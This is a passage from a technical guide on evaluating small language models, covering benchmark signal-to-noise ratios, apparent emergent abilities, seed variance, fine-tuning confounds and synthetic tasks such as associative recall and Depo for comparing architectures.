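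SE(difference) = √(2 × (s² / k + p(1 − p) / n))

This error estimate is cautious because the seeds' scores already contain some of the luck in the questions. It also doesn't account for both designs answering the same questions, which usually makes the estimated difference more precise. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the predicted difference should be about 2.8 times this error.

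Suppose a theory predicts a 5-point advantage for one design, scores are around 40%, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 1,000 questions and one run per design, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the predicted advantage is 1.6 times the standard error. This ratio rises to 2.1 with 5,000 questions and one run per design, or to 2.0 with 1,000 questions and three runs per design. A group testing the theory needs both the extra questions and the extra runs, which together raise the ratio to 3.2. Extra questions take little effort if a program writes them, but each additional run takes as much compute as the first.

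### The signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this kind of check into a single number that a group can compute for any benchmark. The signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the noise is the variation among the last checkpoints of a run:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their mean

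signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Among models of 300 million parameters, for example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU have nearly the same signal (0.056 and 0.054). But the noise is 0.01 for CommonsenseQA and only 0.004 for MMLU, so their signal-to-noise ratios are about 6 and 14.

Checkpoints are a convenient measure of noise because training produces them anyway. To see whether they can stand in for repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of a billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between repeated runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but measuring how much the seed changes scores still requires repeating some runs. Five checkpoints give a rough estimate of the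 noise, and 20 were enough to estimate it within 20% on 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages.

The main test of the ratio was whether it predicts decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training datasets that small models rank in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Heineman and colleagues measured this using models trained on 25 different collections of text, comparing every pair. Random guessing would score about 50%. For models of 60 to 750 million parameters, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone. The study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models, counting some checkpoints of the same run separately.

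The table gives results for seven benchmarks with their ordinary scoring. The ratio comes from models with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of the larger models.

| Benchmark | Content | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | questions about a given passage | 23.8 | 59.7% |
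| ARC Easy | easier school science questions | 21.0 | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible continuation | 11.8 | 74.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 9.8 | 89.0% |
| SocialIQA | questions about social situations | 5.5 | 55.0% |
| Minerva MATH | competition mathematics | 1.9 | 51.0% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics word problems | 1.2 | 46.0% |

ARC Easy and MMLU support decisions at this scale, while choosing by GSM8K or Minerva MATH is no better than chance. SQuAD has the highest ratio in the table among billion-parameter models, yet the scores of 150-million-parameter models on it rank the collections badly. A group should therefore measure the ratio at the model size it plans to use.

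Adding questions helps less than the sampling formula suggests, because it doesn't reduce variation between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that all benchmarks improved up to about 1,000 questions, after which some gained little. AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy. Removing bad questions can help more. Decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher with the 16 MMLU subjects that had the highest signal-to-noise ratios than with the full exam. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

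The check against the floor is still needed alongside the ratio. If 25 models all guess, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is on average 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio near 4 can arise even if none of the models has any ability. The problem is worse with the version in *Tucano 2 Cool*, which divides the mean score by its standard deviation. A model that averages 25% by guessing, with a standard deviation of one point, gets a ratio of 25. *Tucano 2 Cool* guards against this by also checking whether scores rise during training. Only three benchmarks, ENEM, BLUEX and OAB, did reasonably well on both measures.

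The ratio is also limited for testing a theory of mechanism, because its signal comes from models that differ in their training text. A benchmark that separates good text from bad may not separate two architectures. A group testing a theory should replace the overall spread with the difference its theories predict.

### Separate suites for small and large runs

Ettinger and colleagues had to make decisions about the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from experiments on models with at most a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. To find out at what scale each benchmark responds, they evaluated models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOPs. They used 25 small models built for studying scale for the lower part of this range and 70 models released by various developers for the upper part.

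No single suite worked at every scale, so the developers built two. The Base Easy suite is for small runs and measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, which changes before the model starts getting answers right. The Base Main suite uses ordinary scores and is for the final training run and later stages. When choosing the mix of training text, the developers could rely on Base Easy with models of only 30 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens.

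They also applied Heineman and colleagues' ratio, using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and ten other models trained with similar compute. As a result, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where these existed. CruxEval, which asks a model to predict a program's inputs and outputs, tests something they cared about, but it was so noisy that it would have made the average for programming tasks noisier, so they kept it and reported it separately.

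This method is a good one to follow for a group with a theory to test, except that it averages over clusters of benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues formed the clusters mainly by grouping benchmarks that rank models similarly. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, so two benchmarks may rank models alike and still depend on different computations. If the theories make different predictions for only one of the two benchmarks, averaging hides the difference.

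### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark can also be too easy, as the one-hop birth-year test is when it includes no unrelated text. Scores near the ceiling have a small standard error (0.3 points for a score of 99% on 1,000 questions), which can give a false impression of precision. The ceiling is often below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong and a model loses marks for answering those questions correctly.

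Saturation depends on both the models and the test. The table gives Heineman and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratios at the compute budgets of four models of increasing size.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| ARC Easy | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

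HellaSwag loses most of its power to tell models apart because their scores converge, while Minerva MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, only becomes useful at 7 billion parameters. A group that tests a theory in small models and then checks it in large ones may therefore need a different benchmark for each size.

An average over several tasks can hide saturation on one of them. Ettinger and colleagues found that the task groups in their main suite still had headroom at large scale. This is true of the groups as a whole, but on one task in the suite, a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, ten of the twelve large models they compare score between 97.4% and 98.2%.

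A test with adjustable difficulty can separate models that otherwise score alike. Transformers and linear models looked identical on the one-hop test until Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text to the same questions. Transformers then stayed at 99.5% or above, while the linear models fell to between 72% and 98%.

### Use, rescore or replace

A group should use a benchmark unchanged if its models score clearly above the floor and below the ceiling, and the predicted difference is about three times its standard error. If the scores are in that range but the standard error is too large, the formula above gives the number of extra questions and runs needed. If the usual score is flat but the probability of the right answer rises as models grow or train for longer, the group should rescore the benchmark using that probability. If the probability is also flat, or the benchmark responds only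 at a size too large for the group to train for every design, the group should replace the benchmark with a task its models can learn.

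## Getting information from a benchmark on which small models score at chance

Small models can score at chance for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The scoring may hide partial progress, or the ability may be absent below some threshold. Most training runs may fail at a task while a few succeed. The models may also have the ability but lack practice with the question format. Since 2023, researchers have argued over which of these explains emergent capabilities, and their evidence also shows what to try when small models score at chance.

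### Scoring that hides partial progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score produces most sudden jumps. They start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is ℓ, the probability of the right token is

p = e^(−ℓ)

and this rises smoothly too. But many benchmarks give credit only if every token of the answer is right. For an answer of L tokens, if the model gets each token right independently of the others,

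accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

The table shows the effect for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability that each token is right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens, 10 × (1 − p), falls linearly as p rises, while accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the jump. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so it appears to lack the ability. The test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of recording at least one correct answer.

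Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, then a standard example of emergence. When they scored each answer by the number of tokens they had to change to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* describes another early attempt to find gains in small models whose ordinary scores barely change.

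The formula is an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, tokens are not really independent. When adding numbers, for example, one missed carry can spoil the next digit. Partial credit can also mislead in a test of mechanism. A model that adds each column separately and never carries still gets many digits right, so its partial score can rise even though it lacks the mechanism in dispute. To test a theory about carrying, a group should score only the digits that depend on a carry.

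Scoring a problem step by step is another way to give partial credit. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) describes a program that generates questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs, with worked solutions of up to seven steps. Of the 20 models tested, those trained with less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that. Errors that accumulate over the steps could produce this pattern. A model that gets each of seven steps right 60% of the time solves 3% of the problems, while one with 90% accuracy per step solves 48%.

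To test this explanation, Son and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the step at which each answer went wrong. For each step, they fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy. The lines predicted the five strongest models' accuracy at every step except the last, which in the zodiac questions is a simple division. Son and colleagues attribute the exception to accumulated errors, but accumulated errors should make the predictions worse gradually, and the predictions failed only at the last step. The evidence is also limited, because each of the two sets has 50 questions and GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models under test.

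Stepwise scoring suits theories of mechanism because it shows where a model fails, but it requires the model to write down its steps. A theory about reasoning without written steps, like Venuto and Venuto's, needs a separate test of each hop.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a flat score can't be the result of multiplying the probabilities of many tokens. But a model still gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. The right option's probability could rise from 5% to 30% without changing accuracy if another option stayed at 40%.

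Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for hidden progress of this kind. They trained more than 30 Transformers, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed alike on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. On eight of these benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval and two versions of the mathematics test GSM8K, scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the models gave to the right option.

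They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better. It improved even before the loss reached 2.2, as Schaeffer and colleagues' account would predict, but this improvement didn't require any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option gets an average Brier score of

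¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5

while a model that gives each option a probability of 25% gets

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Before the threshold, no model in the study did better than 0.75. A group that rescores a flat benchmark should check both that the new score improves and that it beats the best score possible by guessing.

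If the threshold is real, rescoring can't help and the models have to cross it, but they don't necessarily have to be large. Du and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion parameters followed the same curve as their larger ones because they trained it on 3 trillion tokens. That run still took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 35 times the compute of a run at Allen-Zhu's academic scale.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), since changing either changes the loss. All their models were Transformers, so the results don't show that a linear model with the same loss would have the same abilities. Because they used continuous scores only on the two exams, harsh scoring may still explain part of the flat stretch on GSM8K.

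### Different outcomes from different seeds

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds and found that a jump in performance between two sizes can be partly due to luck. In their main experiment, they trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each size, and each run took up to six hours on a single GPU. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

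In such a case, the average score of a given size is

average = q × s + (1 − q) × f

where q is the share of runs that succeed, s is the successful runs' average score and f is the average of the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that q and s mostly grew gradually with size. The most common score, however, jumped at the size where successful runs became the larger group. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see that jump and may take it for the size at which the ability becomes possible. In fact, successful runs first appeared in smaller models, as soon as these had three layers or two attention heads per layer (heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Models with a single layer never succeeded, at any width, so there was a minimum size, but it was well below the apparent one.

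The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so harsh scoring does not explain it. They found a similar split on MMLU with the released model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training many such models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they randomized the final attention layer and the output layer 80 times and retrained each copy on a mix of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, and the others scored 25% or more. The copies shared most of their original weights, so this is weaker evidence about fully independent runs.

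One of their tasks comes close to a direct test of mechanism. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. They were then tested on new sentences for which the rules give different answers, so a model that follows sentence structure scores 100% and one that follows word order scores zero. Among 80 six-layer models that differed only in random seed, most scored 100% and some scored zero. A theory about which rule such models learn should therefore predict how often they learn each one.

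The remedy for a flat benchmark is to train a small model with more seeds and look at every score. If 20% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Successful and failed runs with the same design and data are also well suited to studying mechanism, because researchers can look for the internal difference between them.

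### Unfamiliar formats and missing practice

A model can learn a fact and still fail to give it in the form a benchmark requires. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model became competent at completing sentences about facts after 70,000 training steps, at answering multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at answering negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000. This suggests that a flat multiple-choice score early in training is weak evidence about which facts the model has learned.

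In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters to measure how much practice affects benchmark scores. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The gaps nearly disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, taken from other sources. They attribute the original gaps to developers having begun to include material resembling the tests in their training data.

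Practice also lowered the scale at which models start to score above chance on MMLU. The table shows results for the older models. The fit is a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of training compute.

| Practice examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance (FLOPs) | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
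| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With the most practice, the threshold is 23 times lower and falls within academic scale.

An easier remedy is to change the format. In the cloze format, the researcher gives the model the question without a list of options, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Under this format, MMLU scores improved more smoothly with compute, and the advantage of newer models disappeared. Switching to the Brier score while keeping the multiple-choice format did not remove the jump.

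These results suggest that the MMLU threshold Du and colleagues found is at least partly the point at which models learn to handle multiple choice. Du and colleagues considered the format but thought question difficulty was a better explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Both factors may contribute. The cloze results show that the format matters for MMLU, but they don't explain why RACE was easier.

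Researchers comparing model designs could easily mistake the effect of more practice on a task for a difference in mechanism. Every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models did well. After the same fine-tuning, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 models followed nearly the same trend.

### How fine-tuning changes the question

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the effect of practice to forecast when untuned models would leave the chance floor. They described performance as flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, and rising in a straight line after that. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, D, and found that E follows

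E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Fine-tuning on more examples let weaker models succeed. Extrapolating the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gave the point at which models would succeed without fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K the method worked from models trained with about a quarter of the compute that success required. On two other benchmarks it worked only from about half.

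Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability that the model already has, or it may speed up the formation of a new mechanism. The difference hardly matters for a forecast, but a test of mechanism depends on it. Suppose a group's theory is that a model learns to chain two facts from ordinary text only if the facts appear in certain positions. If the group fine-tunes its models on chained facts, the models may learn the circuit or a shortcut from the fine-tuning examples. The experiment would then measure how easily each model learns the skill from direct practice, and both the theory and its rivals might predict success.

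König and colleagues describe a similar substitution that misled privacy researchers. Researchers often estimate how much private text a model memorizes during pretraining by fine-tuning a finished model on the text several times. In pretraining, a model usually sees a text once and soon forgets it, so the fine-tuning experiments overstate the privacy risk.

Fine-tuning remains a fair test of some theories. If a theory implies that an architecture cannot perform a computation, a fine-tuned model that performs it refutes the theory. A group can also have the model practice only the format, by fine-tuning it on questions that need one fact and then testing it on questions that need two. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice material need not closely resemble the test. Fine-tuning on their MMLU practice set also removed the gap between newer and older models on two other benchmarks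 that they had converted to multiple choice.

### The dispute over emergence in 2026

Neither side of the original dispute has been proved right about every case. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal states during a single run. They think it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

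There is now direct evidence of such a change for some simple abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds of each size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The models learned it suddenly, at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller ones never did. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten seeds succeeded.

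Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They copied the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each head attends to) of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the improvement. In a synthetic task where they knew the correct pattern, they nudged attention towards it from the start of training. The model then learned smoothly and almost at once, without sudden jumps in performance.

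The second experiment is stronger because the researchers changed the supposed cause and then watched the ability develop. In the first, they chose the heads with the largest effect on the same prompt they used for the test. Copying strings is much simpler than answering exam questions, so neither experiment shows that jumps on MMLU have the same cause.

### Forecasts from public models and reasoning traces

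A jump may also appear because a study includes too few models. A family of released models usually has three to five sizes, not enough to tell a steep curve from a break. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled results from about 100 public models from many families. Training compute isn't comparable across families, so they described each model by its scores on standard benchmarks. Three combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, which roughly reflects general ability, captured nearly 80%. When they used these combinations to measure scale, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and results from models weaker than Llama-2 7B were enough to predict how stronger ones would do.

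The method requires no training, and evaluating 10 to 20 well-chosen models is often enough. But it provides little evidence about mechanism. Nobody has changed one part of these models while keeping the rest the same, and a measure dominated by general ability can't show which computation a task depends on.

Researchers have more recently looked for scores that are informative even for small models. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), Koh, Suk and colleagues introduce one called rBridge. A leading model writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model's score is its loss on that text, with more weight on the tokens that the leading model was most confident about. The table shows how well different scores of a 1-billion-parameter model tracked the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model during training, averaged over six benchmarks.

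| Score of the small model | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.194 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.485 |
| Loss on a leading model's reasoning | 0.867 |
| The same with weights (rBridge) | 0.874 |

Almost all of the gain comes from using written reasoning, and the weights add very little. The low figure for the probability of the correct answer shows that a continuous score isn't automatically useful. The high figures also call for some caution, because both models improved as they trained, and any score that improves steadily will track the larger model's accuracy fairly well.

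Ranking training datasets is a harder test. On two of the easier benchmarks, rBridge used models with under 100 million parameters and put 81% of pairs of datasets in the same order as a 1.2-billion-parameter model did. It needed less than a hundredth of the compute that the best rival score needed.

rBridge has a basic weakness as a test of mechanism, because when the small model predicts a token of the reasoning, it sees all the correct steps that precede that token. It can score well by continuing mathematical prose well, even if it can't work out the steps itself. The score is also still a loss on text, and Allen-Zhu's linear models had lower losses than the Transformer but worse recall.

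### Tests of mechanism and forecasts of scores

After changing the scoring, format or training, a group should write down the rival theories' predictions again. The experiment can still distinguish between the theories only if those predictions differ.

| Remedy | Value for testing a theory of mechanism |
|---|---|
| Partial or stepwise credit | Good, if the theories disagree about the parts that earn credit |
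| Probability of the right answer | Good, once it exceeds what a guesser would get |
| Training past the threshold | Keeps the original test, at a high cost |
| More seeds | Good, if the theories predict how often runs succeed |
| Cloze format | Good, unless the theory is about handling multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Tests what a design can learn, and not what ordinary training teaches it |
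| Snell and colleagues' forecasts, observational scaling laws, rBridge | Forecast a score or rank datasets, without identifying a mechanism |

For the two-hop birth-year questions, several of these remedies look unpromising. The one-hop version showed that the format isn't the obstacle. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. None of the 56 runs near chance stood out, and if each had a 5% chance of success, all 56 would fail only about 6% of the time. This assumes that different designs are equally likely to succeed, which may be wrong. The easiest remaining check is whether the right year's share of the probability given to the three years in the prompt rises above a third as models grow. If it doesn't, the group has to replace the test.

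## Building a small task that separates mechanisms

If neither new scoring nor more training makes a benchmark usable with small models, a group can replace it with a synthetic task. The task can give small models enough examples to learn skills that appear too rarely in ordinary text. The main risk is that the new task doesn't depend on the computation in dispute.

### Designing the task

The group first names one skill that the theories disagree about. For the two-hop birth-year questions, that skill is looking up one fact in the prompt and using the result to look up another. "Reasoning" would be too broad, because nobody could say whether a given example needs it.

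A program must then generate examples that a model can't answer without the skill. If the skill uses information in the prompt, the program invents new names and pairings for every example, so remembering earlier ones doesn't help. If the skill uses facts stored in the parameters, the program keeps the pairings fixed throughout training and leaves them out of the question.

Most first drafts of a task contain shortcuts. The group should list the simplest rules it can think of, such as repeating the last name or always giving the most common answer, and score each one on the task. If any rule does better than guessing, the program that generates the task needs changing.

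The program also needs a difficulty setting, such as the number of pairs in the prompt, that can move the group's models from near-perfect scores down to chance. Ideally, changing this setting leaves everything else the same, especially the amount of training data.

Before using the task on a disputed design, the group should try it on designs whose ranking on the skill is already known. If a design known to be good at the skill doesn't beat one known to be bad at it, something is wrong with the task or the training, and a result for a new design means little.

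### Associative recall and the MAD tasks

Associative recall, the test with paired symbols, is an example of a task that is too easy. Researchers used it to design gated convolutions, which mix tokens with filters that don't change with the input. Gated convolutions solved the task perfectly at most lengths, so they seemed to match attention.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with gated convolutions in 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gated convolutions had higher (worse) perplexity than attention, by up to 2.1 points. The team then picked out tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text. For example, a model that has read "Hakuna Matata means no worries" can complete a second "Hakuna Matata means no" with "worries". Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.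 On these tokens, a 70-million-parameter attention model had a lower perplexity (2.41) than a 1.4-billion-parameter gated convolution model called Hyena (3.43).

The old task had hidden this weakness because it had only one question, at a fixed position, and fewer than 50 symbols. The team therefore designed multi-query associative recall, with 8,192 symbols and several questions at varying positions. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model might have to give the partners of A, C, F, E and B, which are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Two-layer attention models of width 64 solved it at every length up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the number of tokens to exceed 90% accuracy.

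Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues then used the diagnosis to predict what would help a language model. They took a gated convolution model with about 350 million parameters and gave three layers attention only at tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of a pure attention model. When they applied attention at randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity was 6.17. They also found the recall gap between two released 7-billion-parameter models, although different developers had trained them. *Memory by Design* (2026) still uses the task, training its models on 180,000 examples from the original generator.

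Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, built a wider set of tasks called MAD. Three of its six tasks test recall: one is plain, one uses keys and values that span several tokens, and one mixes in irrelevant tokens. The others are copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorizing fixed pairs. They tested 21 two-block architectures at several levels of difficulty, tuning the training settings of each and giving every fixed-memory design the same amount of memory. Then they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

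Hyena variants with better average scores on the small tasks had lower perplexity at every compute budget. The link was noisier between architecture families. Scores on the memorization task didn't predict perplexity, possibly because all the designs scored about the same. The ranking of the language models also changed when they read text as single bytes instead of tokens, with Transformers falling behind, so one set of small-task scores can't predict both rankings.

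### Allen-Zhu's five tasks

Allen-Zhu designed a set of tasks, called a playground, to compare architectures with fewer than 100 million parameters. Each task must require many layers, and the model must answer without writing down intermediate steps. The tasks avoid very long prompts and skills better left to a calculator, such as adding ten-digit numbers.

| Task | What the model does | What makes it harder |
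|---|---|---|
| Depo | follows links in the prompt for k steps | more links, more steps |
| Brevo | lists everything an item depends on, in a valid order | more items |
| Capo | stores invented biographies in its parameters | more biographies per parameter |
| Mano | evaluates nested arithmetic modulo 23 from memorized tables | longer expressions |
| Lano | writes sentences that obey an invented grammar | more levels of rules |

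A Depo question is easy to work by hand. Allen-Zhu gives the links as pairs of names, followed by questions that each state a number of steps and a starting name. With only six names, the prompt might contain

F C, A D, E A, B F, D B, C E

where the second name in each pair follows the first. Suppose the question asks for the name three steps after A. The pair "A D" leads to D, "D B" leads to B, and "B F" leads to F, so the answer is F. The model has to produce F at once. If it could write D and B first, each step would be a single look-up.

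The links always form a closed loop, here A, D, B, F, C, E and back to A, so every name has exactly one successor. The program shuffles the pairs because if they were in loop order, "A D, D B, B F, F C, C E, E A", a model could find the answer by moving two pairs to the right of "A D", without following any links. Depo1, the version with short names, has at least 225 names at test time, so a random guess from the list is right less than once in 200 tries. Training also includes shorter loops and questions with fewer steps, because models learn to take one step before they learn two.

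Even a perfect Depo score would not reveal the algorithm a model uses. Allen-Zhu's models have 8 or 12 layers, yet some answer 16-step questions, so they can't be taking one step per layer. They might first work out which name lies two steps from each name, and then chain these two-step links. Allen-Zhu mentions preliminary probing in which models processed the links before the first question, but gives no details.

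At least one of the tasks, Brevo, seems to need many layers. On its largest graphs, a plain Transformer with 12 layers of width 512 scored 40%, while one with 8 layers of width 768 scored 10% despite having about 50% more parameters.

### The first comparison and Canon layers

On most tasks, the largest models are the size of GPT-2 Small. By the usual approximation, the longest Depo1 run at that size takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a fiftieth of what a run at academic scale takes. Allen-Zhu trained each design at several learning rates and reported the best result.

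In the first comparison, GLA was the weakest overall. Mamba2 did best on the two knowledge tasks, Capo and Mano. Gated DeltaNet beat the Transformer on Brevo, but the Transformer led on Depo and Lano. Allen-Zhu calls this comparison partly unfair because Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet contain a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, while the versions of GLA and the Transformer tested had none.

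Canon layers supply this mixing to any design. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the model, a Canon layer replaces it with

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose an entry is 1 for the current token and 2 for the one before, and the only nonzero weight is w₁ = 0.5. The entry then becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Each block of a model can hold up to four Canon layers, placed before and inside the attention part (or its linear substitute) and before and inside the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Together, these layers add less than 0.5% to the parameters of a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

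A plain Transformer normally needs two attention layers for recall by induction, but a Canon layer can replace the first. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer needed a width of at least 128, but with Canon layers a width of 16 was enough.

The layers substantially changed the results on the five tasks. When training included questions of up to 8 steps, a plain Transformer scored close to zero on 4-step Depo1 questions, while one with Canon layers scored above 50% on 8-step questions. GLA improved from 1 step to 4 and matched or beat Mamba2. Removing Mamba2's built-in convolution lowered its performance to the level of plain GLA, which suggests that the convolution mattered more than the state-space design around it. Gated DeltaNet gained the least. With Canon layers in every design, the order was as follows.

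| Task | Result with Canon layers in every design |
|---|---|
| Depo | Transformer reaches 8 steps on Depo1 and 16 on Depo2; the linear models reach 4 on both |
| Brevo | Gated DeltaNet equal to or slightly above the Transformer and GLA; Mamba2 last |
| Capo | linear models store about 40% more than the Transformer |
| Mano | Mamba2, the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet about equal; GLA last |
| Lano | Transformer first; linear models about equal |

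These results measure how fast a design learns with a fixed amount of training. A low score doesn't show that a design could never learn the skill, and Allen-Zhu expects a plain Transformer with unlimited training could match the Canon version on Depo2. On Capo, models see each biography 100 times, and the differences between designs shrink if they see it 1,000 times. A theory that a design can't perform a computation needs other evidence, such as a proof or a score that stays flat however long training lasts.

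### Using the tasks to test explanations

The tasks can also help explain a result, such as the linear models' weakness on Depo. Too little space in their fixed-size memory seems an unlikely cause, because the list of links in the smallest Depo2 setting takes fewer than 1,700 bits, while Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers at the largest size tested. A single Mamba2 layer also does well when every question has only one step. Allen-Zhu concludes that the models store and retrieve the links slightly inaccurately and that the errors accumulate from step to step. The linear models struggled to reach 99% on one- and two-step questions, which fits this account, although nobody intervened on the memory to test it directly.

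Canon layers raise a similar question, because saving one attention layer seems too small a benefit to explain why they double or quadruple the number of steps a model can handle. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the benefit. They should have given most of it if the first Canon layers help by joining the tokens of each name into a unit, which would make everything later easier. In some runs, the learning curves for one-step questions were almost identical with and without Canon layers, while those for 2 to 16 steps separated. If the layers made single look-ups easier, one-step questions should have improved too.

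Allen-Zhu prefers the explanation that Canon layers speed up learning in stages. On this account, a model learning three steps has to adjust what its lower layers computed for two steps, both at earlier tokens and at the current one. Canon layers give those adjustments a direct route. The experiments count against the simpler explanations but support this one only indirectly, because they do not measure the adjustments.

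### CogScale

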